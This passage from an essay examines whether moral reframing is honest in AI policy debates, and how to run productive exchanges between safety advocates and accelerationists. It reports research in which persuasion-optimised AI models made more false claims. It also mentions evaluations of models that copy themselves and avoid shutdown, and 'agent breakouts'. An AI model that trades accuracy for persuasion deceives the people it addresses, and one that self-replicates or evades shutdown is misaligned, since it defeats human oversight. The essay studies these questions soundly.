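Whether the second premise is true depends on the setting. A childless shop assistant who tells a parent that a pram folds with one hand deceives nobody, because the parent doesn't suppose that the assistant wants a pram. The assistant would be lying, though, if they added, "It's the one I bought for my daughter." People usually expect a political speaker to mean what they say. Someone who heard Miller call superintelligence a false god might well have assumed that he believed in God, though he was agnostic.

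Such assumptions may partly explain why moral reframing works, as Wolsko and colleagues' study of environmental appeals suggested. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla point out a related problem in a 2023 experiment by Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer about a fictional Democratic candidate. The conservatives who read his appeal to tradition and loyalty also read that these were his principles, so they may have supported him because he seemed genuine.

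A speaker relies on an error if their reframed argument works only while the audience mistakes them for an insider. But if the argument works because the audience learns something from it, the speaker can be open about their own values and lose little persuasive force. For example, either a general or a pacifist could convince a liberal that the military reduces inequality.

The objection's two premises are also not enough to establish its conclusion. The speaker has to know about the misunderstanding and let it stand. Even then, the hearer is mistaken about the speaker but may be right about the law under discussion. The mistake is serious when the hearer relies on the speaker's judgment. A senator who cannot assess how AI systems work may reason that a fellow patriot who understands them is worried, so she should be too. If the speaker is not the patriot she imagines, the senator has lost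 her main reason for agreeing.

A speaker can also manipulate an audience without deceiving it. Someone could say that they see nothing wrong with genetic engineering and then spend an hour inflaming their listeners' fear of it. They have hidden nothing, but they are exploiting a fear they think is groundless. Speakers should therefore borrow only values they think a reasonable person could hold.

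### Locke, Rawls and Schwartzman on borrowed premises

The philosopher John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) lists four ways in which people try to win others over in argument. One is to press a man "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". Locke noted that people already called this *ad hominem*, a name that today usually means a personal attack. He did not call it dishonest, but he thought it achieved little. A person who learns that their principles lead to an unwelcome conclusion knows that they have made a mistake somewhere, but only evidence about the subject itself can show that their opponent is right.

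For example, a safety advocate might tell an accelerationist that anyone who hates unaccountable power should not let a company run a system that the company cannot shut down. The accelerationist could resolve the conflict by accepting a law against such systems or by deciding that some unaccountable power is tolerable, so the argument doesn't show that the law is a good one. The advocate doesn't need to share any of the premises if they claim only to have found a conflict, but they could be accused of dishonesty if they present the same argument as their own case for the law.

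Three centuries later, the political philosopher John Rawls set a stricter standard in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). He thought that citizens who justify fundamental political decisions to one another should argue from premises they accept themselves and think others could reasonably accept. He separately allowed what he called conjecture, in which a speaker reasons from what they take to be other people's religious or secular doctrines to show those people that, despite what they might think, they can support a fair democratic order. For example, a secular citizen might use conjecture to argue that Islam permits religious freedom.

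Rawls required conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative". Speakers must explain their intentions and state that they do not assert the premises they argue from. They must also say that they are trying to clear up a misunderstanding, which may be partly their own. Meeting these conditions defeats the second premise of the objection, since the hearer knows whose values the argument rests on. But Rawls was defending conjecture as a way to win support for constitutional democracy, and a law on AI licensing is a much more ordinary matter. His conditions are a test of whether a reframed argument is honest, and probably few of the messages in the reframing experiments would pass it.

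Rawls also writes in the same article that giving justifications to one group after another until everybody has one does not provide a basis that all citizens share. This is awkward for value-matching. A campaign that told libertarians that an AI law protects freedom, nationalists that it weakens China, and parents that it protects children might win a majority whose members disagreed about what the law was for. They would then quarrel as soon as an official had to interpret it.

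In *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012), the legal scholar Micah Schwartzman develops Rawls's idea and defends it against three objections. Critics may call the speaker insincere, accuse them of cultural imperialism, or deny that an outsider has the authority to interpret other people's beliefs. *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, by Stevens and Clayton, describes his answer to the last objection. Outsiders can show how seriously they have studied the doctrine, and a doctrine that cannot be explained to outsiders is a poor basis for exercising political power over them. A safety advocate who has asked several open-source developers to correct her account of software freedom has more standing to argue from it than one who has read a single manifesto.

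### Open speakers who still seem insincere

Wong (2019) argues in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour* that politicians and philosophers can reason honestly from a faith they do not share, provided they disclose their own beliefs and intentions and are truly willing to revise their views, even the liberal principles they are defending. In reply, Stevens and Clayton doubt that openness is enough in practice.

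Wong's example is Senator Bernie Sanders's 2015 speech at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. Sanders said he was a secular Jew, then quoted the New Testament to argue that Christians should regard income inequality as one of the greatest moral issues of the time. The students responded with "polite scepticism", according to the headline of a Guardian report that Wong cites.

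Stevens and Clayton accept that someone who meets both conditions is honest, but they object that listeners may not believe it. An outsider who explains what a faith really requires can seem biased, arrogant or ignorant, and a disclaimer may make matters worse. Someone who says "I think your belief is false, but if I held it, I would support this law" is candid but also suggests that the belief is silly. Stevens and Clayton therefore want people who share the faith to do most of the persuading.

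They argue for this conclusion but offer no experiments. They are discussing believers who reject basic principles of a free society, whereas accelerationists and safety advocates agree about most of those principles. An accelerationist is less likely to resent an outsider's opinion on liberty than a Christian is to resent an atheist's reading of the Gospels. But finding an insider is still good advice in the AI dispute, and it removes the honesty problem if the insider believes the conclusion. AE Studio gave similar advice about approaching conservatives.

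### How many partisans would send a reframed message

Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla tested whether scruples stop people from using the technique. In a preregistered online study, 249 American liberals who cared about the environment imagined they worked for a non-profit and had to open a workshop for local conservatives. They chose between two messages of similar length. One used liberal language, referring to poor communities and greedy corporations, and the other appealed to conservative values such as national pride. Seventy-three percent (182 people) chose the conservative message.

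People who chose the liberal message gave more weight to being true to their own beliefs, while those who chose the other message tended to say that it was more likely to work. How strongly participants identified with environmentalists made no clear difference to their choice.

The participants also rated how they would feel about using each message, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The positive feelings were comfort, contentment and sincerity, and the negative ones were dishonesty, impurity and self-disgust.

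| Participants | Message | Positive feelings | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 who chose the conservative message | Conservative | 3.09 | 1.28 |
| 182 who chose the conservative message | Liberal | 3.27 | 1.16 |
| 67 who chose the liberal message | Conservative | 3.17 | 1.32 |
| 67 who chose the liberal message | Liberal | 3.75 | 1.08 |

Even people who chose the reframed message felt slightly better about the one that wasn't reframed, but no group's average discomfort was far above the minimum. This agrees with Feinberg and Willer's 2015 finding that most people who thought a reframed argument was more persuasive were willing to send it.

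The 73% figure is probably too high for real life, because participants faced no conservatives and no friends who might accuse them of selling out. They were also liberals writing about one issue, so the result is weak evidence of how an alignment researcher would feel about praising American dominance. The study shows that most of these liberals were not much troubled by reframing, but it cannot show that reframing is honest. Some who refused the patriotic message gave honesty as a reason, including one who said it might work better in some communities but "felt too disingenuous".

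The written comments also cast doubt on Feinberg and Willer's hope that reframing could lead to mutual understanding by requiring people to study their rivals' perspective. One participant chose the conservative message because "Conservatives broadly do not care about" the suffering of the poor. This participant despised the audience but still adapted to it, which shows that a speaker can learn which words appeal to the other side without understanding anything else about them.

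### Lakoff's worry about strengthening the other side's values

According to Feinberg and Willer, the linguist George Lakoff objects that a reframed argument may win support on one issue while reinforcing values that the speaker opposes on every other issue. This objection would apply even to speakers who are completely open about their own values. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla add that appealing to one conservative value might activate the audience's whole conservative outlook and so make them less receptive to a progressive policy.

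Neither pair of researchers cites an experiment that measured this. A single message is unlikely to strengthen anyone's values much, since most messages in the large climate experiments shifted opinions by only a few points. The risk is greater when a whole movement repeats the same appeal for years, because the audience then hears even its opponents treating the value as the right way to judge the issue. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla reply that loyalty, authority and purity are not bad in themselves, and that what matters is the action a speaker connects them with. Lakoff's objection matters little to a speaker who agrees with them, but it is a serious problem for one who thinks the value itself is causing the harm.

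Feinberg and Willer concede that moral reframing is "no more moral than the ends to which it is put". They cite the Nazis' appeals to purity, loyalty and authority, and Stalin's and the Khmer Rouge's appeals to authority and fairness. The point is true, but it does not resolve the objection about deception, since a person can deceive for a good end. It also does not help in the AI dispute, where each camp believes its ends would save millions of lives.

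### Accuracy when persuasion is the only goal

A speaker who cares only about results may also start saying false things without deciding to. Hackenburg and colleagues found this pattern in AI models instructed to argue about British politics. Telling a model to use plenty of facts was one cause. Another, used with some models, was a second program that compared at least 12 possible replies at each turn and picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. For the open-source models, this program raised the average persuasive effect by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

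In an average conversation, a model made 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. When the researchers combined the features that persuaded people most, it made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate.

The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of the effort to persuade, though persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict. Training the open-source models on successful conversations made them more accurate, though no more persuasive, and Engagious improved its script by making it more factual. But a campaigner who tests ten drafts and keeps the most effective one is doing much the same thing as that second program. The test doesn't check whether the winning draft is true, so someone has to do that separately, preferably a person who wants to find errors.

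### Rules for a speaker

These arguments suggest four working rules.

1. Say whose premise it is. "You care about keeping power out of a few hands, so look at what this law does" is enough, and it avoids the insulting disclaimer that worries Stevens and Clayton. A speaker who shares the value can say so.
2. Use only links that you believe. The value may belong to the audience, but the factual claim that connects it to the conclusion is the speaker's own assertion.
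3. Give your own reason when someone asks. A speaker need not open with it, but should not dodge the question or answer with another borrowed reason.
4. Tell each audience only what you would be willing for the others to hear. Different audiences can hear different reasons, as long as the reasons do not contradict one another.

Following the rules may make an argument less persuasive, particularly if the audience was responding to someone they took for an insider. The size of this loss is unclear, but it is smaller in the AI dispute than in a campaign aimed at strangers, because the people involved read one another's posts and would probably discover a hidden motive anyway.

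### A safety advocate who appeals to rivalry with China

Suppose a safety advocate thinks that a race between the United States and China is one of the most likely causes of a catastrophe. The advocate wants Congress to make AI companies protect their models against theft, and is meeting an official who wants America to win. The advocate could honestly say, "I would rather neither country raced. But you want America to stay ahead, and anyone who steals a model gets years of American work for nothing." The official then knows that the advocate does not share the goal of winning, and the advocate believes that theft would help China. The advocate also has their own reason to want the law, because a thief might remove a model's safeguards.

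AE Studio's case for funding safety research is harder to make in this way because it depends on the claim that the research also makes AI systems more capable. An advocate who doubts this claim should not use it. If they believe it, then by their own reasoning the research would speed up the race they fear. They would have to think that the gain in safety outweighs this, and should say so if the official asks.

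Lakoff's worry applies fully here, because the advocate thinks the rivalry itself is the danger. An accelerationist could report that even the safety camp wants to beat China, and leave out the sentence about preferring no race. The advocate would do better to appeal to national security without invoking the rivalry, by arguing that an AI system outside anyone's control could damage American power stations whichever country was ahead. The official may find this argument less exciting, but it draws on a concern the advocate shares.

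### An accelerationist who appeals to safety while opposing every rule

An accelerationist might tell safety advocates that a licensing law would make AI more dangerous because developers would move to countries with no rules. If he believes this, his argument is legitimate, and it may be correct even though he opposes other rules too.

Suspicion is reasonable when he raises a new safety objection to each proposal. He may say that government testing would leak secrets, that testing by private firms would create false confidence, and that compulsory incident reports would discourage companies from looking for faults. Each objection has some merit. But if Congress fixed the problem he named and he raised another, safety would determine his position no more than fairness does in the affirmative action example. A safety advocate can test this by asking, "If the law applied in every country that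 trains large models, would you support it?"

He might answer yes, or describe another rule that he would accept. Someone who has disliked every proposal so far may still sincerely care about safety and prefer voluntary standards or insurance. If no rule could satisfy him, he can keep the argument and change how he introduces it: "I would oppose this law anyway, because I don't think governments should license software. But you want fewer accidents, and I think it would cause more." The safety advocate then knows that answering the point about accidents will not win his support, though it may still be worth answering for others who find it convincing. The reader of *What is up with e/acc* who was committed to not banning technology was similarly open.

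## Setting up an exchange and judging whether it happened

Persuasion requires only the audience to change its mind, so a speaker can make an honest argument that is well matched to the audience without changing their own view. In an exchange, either side can change its mind.

According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 60% of the participants who had known little about AI risk raised their estimate of it after a public event at Harvard, and none lowered it. The few self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them. Participants also felt more confident in their views, including those whose estimates stayed the same. Many of those who came were probably worried already, since 96% agreed after the event that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a separate survey of Harvard undergraduates.

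These results show only how the audience's views changed. A safety advocate might well be pleased with them, but greater confidence among people who did not change their minds could make a later exchange with those people harder.

### Four signs of an exchange

The easiest sign to check is whether each side can state the other's view to the other's satisfaction. A skilled debater can do this without taking the view seriously, so it is only a minimum requirement.

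Both sides should also name cruxes, such as "I would support compulsory testing if an independent evaluator found that a model had copied itself to outside computers." A crux is more useful if the speaker adds a date and says how likely they think it is. "I would worry if AI turned out to be dangerous" is not a useful crux, because the two sides would disagree about whether it had happened.

Another sign is that estimates or positions move on both sides. They need not move by the same amount, or even towards each other, since a good discussion can reveal that two people disagree more than they thought. The reasons for the change matter as much as the numbers, because someone who raises their estimate after a news report during the talks has not learned from the other side.

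Finally, the two sides may write a joint text setting out what they agree on and where they still differ. The text is weak evidence of an exchange if both could sign it without learning anything. Anthropic and the Trump administration announced the White House accord together, and two months later Amodei was asking Congress for more.

### How moral arguments affect willingness to compromise

There is experimental evidence that moral arguments can make people less willing to compromise. This is a possible drawback of opening talks with moral reframing, which otherwise seems a natural way to start because it shows the other side that the speaker takes their values seriously. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports three online experiments with American adults. The first, with 2,151 participants, concerned technology that police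 use to detect crime. The other two, with 1,590 and 1,015, concerned algorithms that help companies choose whom to hire.

Everyone read a neutral description of the technology. Some then read moral arguments that it was harmful, unfair or a threat to liberty, and others read practical arguments that it was expensive and inefficient. In the first two experiments, participants had given their opinions a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how those opinions changed.

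Both kinds of argument turned people against the technology by similar amounts, between 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations. They differed in their effect on moral conviction, meaning how far people connected their opinion with fundamental right and wrong. The moral arguments strengthened it by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations compared with the neutral description. The practical arguments weakened it by 0.10 to 0.20, although the smallest drop, in the first experiment, could have been chance.

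Only the third experiment measured willingness to compromise. Participants rated two politicians who shared their opinion of the algorithm, one who would vote against any other proposal and one who would make concessions to gain something elsewhere. They rated two managers in the same way. They also played a game for money with a partner who held the opposite opinion. Each player chose among six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and a deal required both to choose the same one.

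The table shows how much the two groups differed, in standard deviations, from people who read only the neutral description. Some figures come from subtracting one reported difference from another.

| Measure | Moral arguments | Practical arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the uncompromising politician | +0.22 | +0.06 |
| Support for the politician who makes concessions | −0.18 | −0.07 |
| Willingness to work with the uncompromising manager | +0.15 | +0.01 |
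| Willingness to work with the manager who makes concessions | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Share of the payoff offered to the opponent in the game | −0.16 | −0.06 |

The moral arguments made people less compromising on every measure, but the effects are small and some only just reached statistical significance. A randomly chosen reader of the moral arguments would be a less generous player than a randomly chosen reader of the neutral description about 55% of the time.

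The practical arguments made almost no difference. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had predicted that they would make people more willing to compromise than the neutral description did, but found no good evidence that they did. Avoiding moral arguments may therefore keep a speaker from making talks harder, but the speaker should not expect it to make them easier. In the game, even the advantage over moral arguments is uncertain, because the gap between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

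The experiments did not match arguments to each reader's values, so they are evidence about moral arguments in general, not reframed ones specifically. A matched argument might strengthen moral conviction more, because it ties the issue to something the reader already considers fundamental. Kodapanakkal and colleagues also found that moral arguments provoked more anger and disgust, and that people who felt more disgust tended to have stronger moral convictions. In Feinberg and Willer's 2013 experiment, disgust partly explained why the purity message succeeded. An argument that AI contaminates human life might win over some religious conservatives but leave them unwilling to accept any law short of a ban.

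Campaigners and negotiators should therefore use moral reframing differently. A campaigner may want supporters who refuse to compromise. But if safety advocates spend a year telling voters that AI companies are tyrants, voters may prefer representatives who reject every deal, including ones the advocates would like.

A negotiator can match non-moral values. A safety advocate might point out to an accelerationist who cares about speed that OpenAI paused the training of its latest model for more than two weeks in 2026, and that better containment would prevent such interruptions. The accelerationist could object that, under a licensing law, officials would take months to assess a model that is out of date within a year.

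This approach suits people who regard the issue as practical. Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which practical arguments failed to persuade people whose attitudes were already moral. Someone who holds a position sacred may take talk of costs as an insult, so it is better to start by acknowledging their position than by discussing costs.

### What students learn from a course in reframing

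Selterman and colleagues taught reframing with Perspectives, a programme of five to eight half-hour online lessons on disagreement, including one on moral foundations. In their first study, they assigned classes of university students to take it either immediately or later. All the students then answered six multiple-choice questions about which argument would best persuade a liberal or a conservative on subjects such as healthcare and police spending.

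Students who had taken the course chose the expected answer 61% of the time, compared with 49% for those still waiting, a difference of less than one question out of six. In the second study, 300 students answered the same questions before and after the course, and their average rose from 3.36 to 4.07 out of 6. This study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from having seen the questions before.

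The students may simply have remembered that conservatives are supposed to respond to loyalty and purity, because the researchers took the correct answers from the lesson on moral foundations. No conservatives judged the arguments. The researchers analysed 320 of the 775 students who enrolled in the first study, mostly because many of the others never took the final quiz. Welker and Duong, two of the three authors, work for the institute that created the course.

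The students' scores were unrelated to how much they disliked the other political side, so a high score does not indicate goodwill. The course might still be useful preparation for a meeting, especially since students who preferred black-and-white answers did worse on the quiz. But an organiser in the AI dispute would need a different test, in which participants describe an accelerationist's or safety advocate's reasons and a member of that camp marks the answer.

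### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the most thorough exchange on record, which took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute had already run a large tournament on threats to humanity, in which forecasters and experts hardly influenced each other. Some critics blamed a lack of serious discussion, so the institute set up an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

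The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, each of whom had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well, found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

The sceptics read essays arguing that AI could be dangerous. Both groups argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views before suggesting cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

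The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but this is weak evidence that the sceptics persuaded them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that could easily have come from the discussion, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, so that group moved in no clear direction.

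Misunderstanding probably did not cause the failure to converge. In a final survey, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and its version of the other side's case closely matched the other side's own. But Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves and did not ask participants whether the other group understood them. Some participants complained that it did not. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group.

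The two groups suggested about 250 cruxes, and everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned participants would worry less if it did not. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

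Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a discovery that would lower it to 6.2%. Then their estimate without the discovery must be 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

A sceptic at 0.1% has much less room to update. If they thought there was more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%, their estimate today would already be above 0.1%. People who are very confident and consistent therefore cannot expect to change their minds much, even if they are willing to, so an organiser should not take their small expected updates as a sign of stubbornness.

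The remaining disagreement seems to be about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of more intelligent species has often been disastrous for less intelligent ones. Both groups also said they would learn something from knowing whether their own peers had changed their minds, so a person who hears a good argument alone may wait to see what their colleagues think of it.

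Value-matching played no visible part in this. The participants already agreed that a catastrophe would be terrible, and one sceptic said that both a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying were "too damn high". Matching the kind of evidence to the audience might have helped. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views, and the agent breakouts of 2026 resemble what they had in mind. Asking the same 22 people again would be an inexpensive way to find out whether such evidence does shift their views.

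Several of the sceptics said they worried about AI, so they were not necessarily accelerationists. The researchers had also chosen participants who seemed collaborative. An e/acc adherent and an advocate of a worldwide halt might not have stayed polite for eight weeks.

### Joint texts by people who disagree

Two opposing publications from April 2025 led to a more productive exchange. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, described a future in which AI automates AI research and soon transforms the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

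That July, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for something about the near future on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find nothing. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who belonged to neither team, wrote a first draft of their shared views, and the others rewrote it until each was satisfied. Asterisk published the result as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement.

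Both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment, that today's AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that independent auditors should regularly examine the most advanced models. They want stronger whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such rapid improvement is possible, but can support the same transparency rules because they think openness is useful anyway.

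Some of the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Both teams accept that "strong AGI" arriving within the next decade would not be a normal technology, but they define strong AGI as a system that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply, which hardly anyone would call normal. They still disagree about whether it will arrive soon.

The essay meets the test of stating the other side's view, because each team approved the description of its own position. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, "It is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another". Carlini's role probably mattered because someone outside both teams can write a sentence that neither would have thought of and both can accept.

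The essay does less well on cruxes. Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded elsewhere that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI systems began to improve themselves, but neither team listed dated events that would change its mind. When a commenter asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's view, the teams said they were working together on measurements that could distinguish their two predicted futures. That is a sensible answer, but it postpones naming the cruxes.

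Between April and the joint essay, three *AI 2027* authors moved their median forecasts for strong AGI, one from 2028 to 2030, one from 2031 to 2035 and one from 2031 to 2033. This brought them closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, but they attributed the change to events and to improvements in their own forecasting model.

Neither team seems to have chosen arguments to fit the other's values. They looked for policies that both could support for their own reasons. They also stated that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, which is reassuring coming from the *AI 2027* team, though the team gave up little by signing it. The statement resembles a symbolic concession, but there is no sign that the team intended it as one. In any case, Narayanan and Kapoor are not accelerationists, since they think AI will change the world slowly and want rules for it.

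An earlier text by Kokotajlo came closer to crossing the divide. In September 2024, after months of angry argument, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. A few weeks later, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, published four proposals together in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They introduced themselves as people who disagreed. They also discussed the proposals on a podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, which presented their partnership as collaboration across political lines.

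Ball, who later joined the Trump administration's Office of Science and Technology Policy, does not oppose all regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. That may suit the small companies and open-source developers whom accelerationists want to protect.

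The proposal meets the test of a joint text and shows that people who disagree can agree on a specific rule. It doesn't record how they reached agreement or whether either side changed its position. Transparency is also an easy subject to agree on, because someone who expects a catastrophe wants early warning and someone who doubts it can expect the published facts to be reassuring. Each could support transparency without adopting the other's values.

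Kokotajlo helped to write both texts, so they are weaker evidence about the safety camp as a whole and may mainly show what one unusually willing person can do. A proposal from a single institution is not a joint text in this sense either. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) suggest that the disputants need both a world in which people keep meaningful control over their lives and enough stability among rival powers to build it. This proposal would be better evidence of exchange if members of the opposing camps had negotiated the wording.

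### Public debate in 2025 and 2026

The public argument between Amodei and Sacks had more influence on policy than any of these discussions, but it was a much poorer exchange. Each man answered the other's objections in front of his own supporters. Neither appears to have published an account of the other's view that the other accepted, or to have named evidence that would change his own mind. Amodei's appeals to American leadership were value-matching, but Sacks did not drop his accusations.

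Leaders also find it hard to concede a point in public because their employees, investors and voters are listening. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's offer on evaluators was a real shift, but he and Amodei were already on the same side about whether to slow down.

Debates on a stage have a similar problem. Organisers often poll the audience before and after, so a speaker who admits that the opponent has a good point risks losing the contest. Organisers could also poll the speakers, have each summarise the other's case before attacking it, and ask them at the end which argument had troubled them most. The debate would be less exciting, and some well-known advocates would refuse to take part.

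### A procedure for a meeting

Suppose an organiser wants safety advocates and accelerationists to discuss a bill that would require independent testing of the most powerful AI models. Six people are enough, three from each side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* raises the possibility that a smaller group of people who work well together, more time and meetings in person might have produced better results than the project did.

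The organiser should invite people who can speak for themselves, because a lobbyist whose employer has fixed the position in advance cannot change it. Since participants care what their peers think, it helps if each side includes two people who respect each other. Everyone should disclose any money they stand to gain or lose from the bill. The organiser also needs a moderator and a writer whom both sides trust and who have not campaigned on the bill.

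Value-matching is most useful in the invitation. An open-source developer is more likely to come if the organiser can truthfully say that the group will discuss how to exempt small developers from the bill. The organiser should also say plainly that they hope everyone will consider changing their mind.

The meeting could then run in this order:

1. Before they meet, participants privately write down their position on the bill, the strongest reason for it, and their estimate of the danger it addresses. The question should name the outcome precisely. One reader of the institute's summary thought that extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction, so a question about extinction alone would have misrepresented their concern.
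2. The moderator opens with the practical choice, such as who would do the testing and how long it would take. Participants leave accusations and appeals to moral duty until they understand each other's positions.
3. Each participant describes an opponent's view, and the opponent corrects the description until they accept it.
4. Anyone who now sees something important that they can sincerely acknowledge does so, without adding a "but".
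5. Each participant writes down at least one crux, with a date, the chance that it will happen, and what they would estimate in either case.
6. The writer drafts a page listing agreements, disagreements and cruxes, and the participants edit it until all of them would sign.
7. Participants privately repeat the answers they gave at the start and explain any change, separating arguments they heard at the meeting from news. They do this again a month later, and when the first crux falls due.

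The moderator should check that each participant's cruxes are consistent with the probabilities they give. Suppose an accelerationist puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% and sees a 10% chance that an evaluator will catch a model copying itself to outside computers by the end of 2027. If he says that discovery would raise his estimate to 20%, his estimate today should be at least 2%, because 10% of 20% is 2%. He may have overstated how much the discovery would affect him, or his present estimate may be too low, and the safety advocates would learn something new from either answer.

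The organiser should keep each draft and decide beforehand what would count as failure.

| Sign of exchange | What to record | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Each side can state the other's view | Every description and the corrections to it | Someone still rejects the description of their view |
| Both sides name cruxes | The events, dates, chances and resulting estimates | One side names none, or only events that cannot happen before Congress votes |
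| Both sides move | Private answers before, after and a month later, with reasons | Only one side moves, or the reasons have nothing to do with the discussion |
| They write a joint text | Every draft, and the points that participants refused to sign | It contains only what everyone had written before the meeting |

The organiser should judge movement less strictly than the other signs. The forecasters and experts worked for weeks and barely changed their estimates, so the organiser shouldn't expect much from a single day. If nobody moves but both sides name good cruxes, the meeting has produced something they can use when the evidence arrives. If only the accelerationists move, the organiser should report that the safety advocates persuaded them.

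A meeting has failed if either side cannot describe the other accurately or will not say what would change its mind, even if everyone enjoyed it and signed a statement. The organiser should write down these criteria before sending invitations, because after a friendly day it will be tempting to count friendliness as success.
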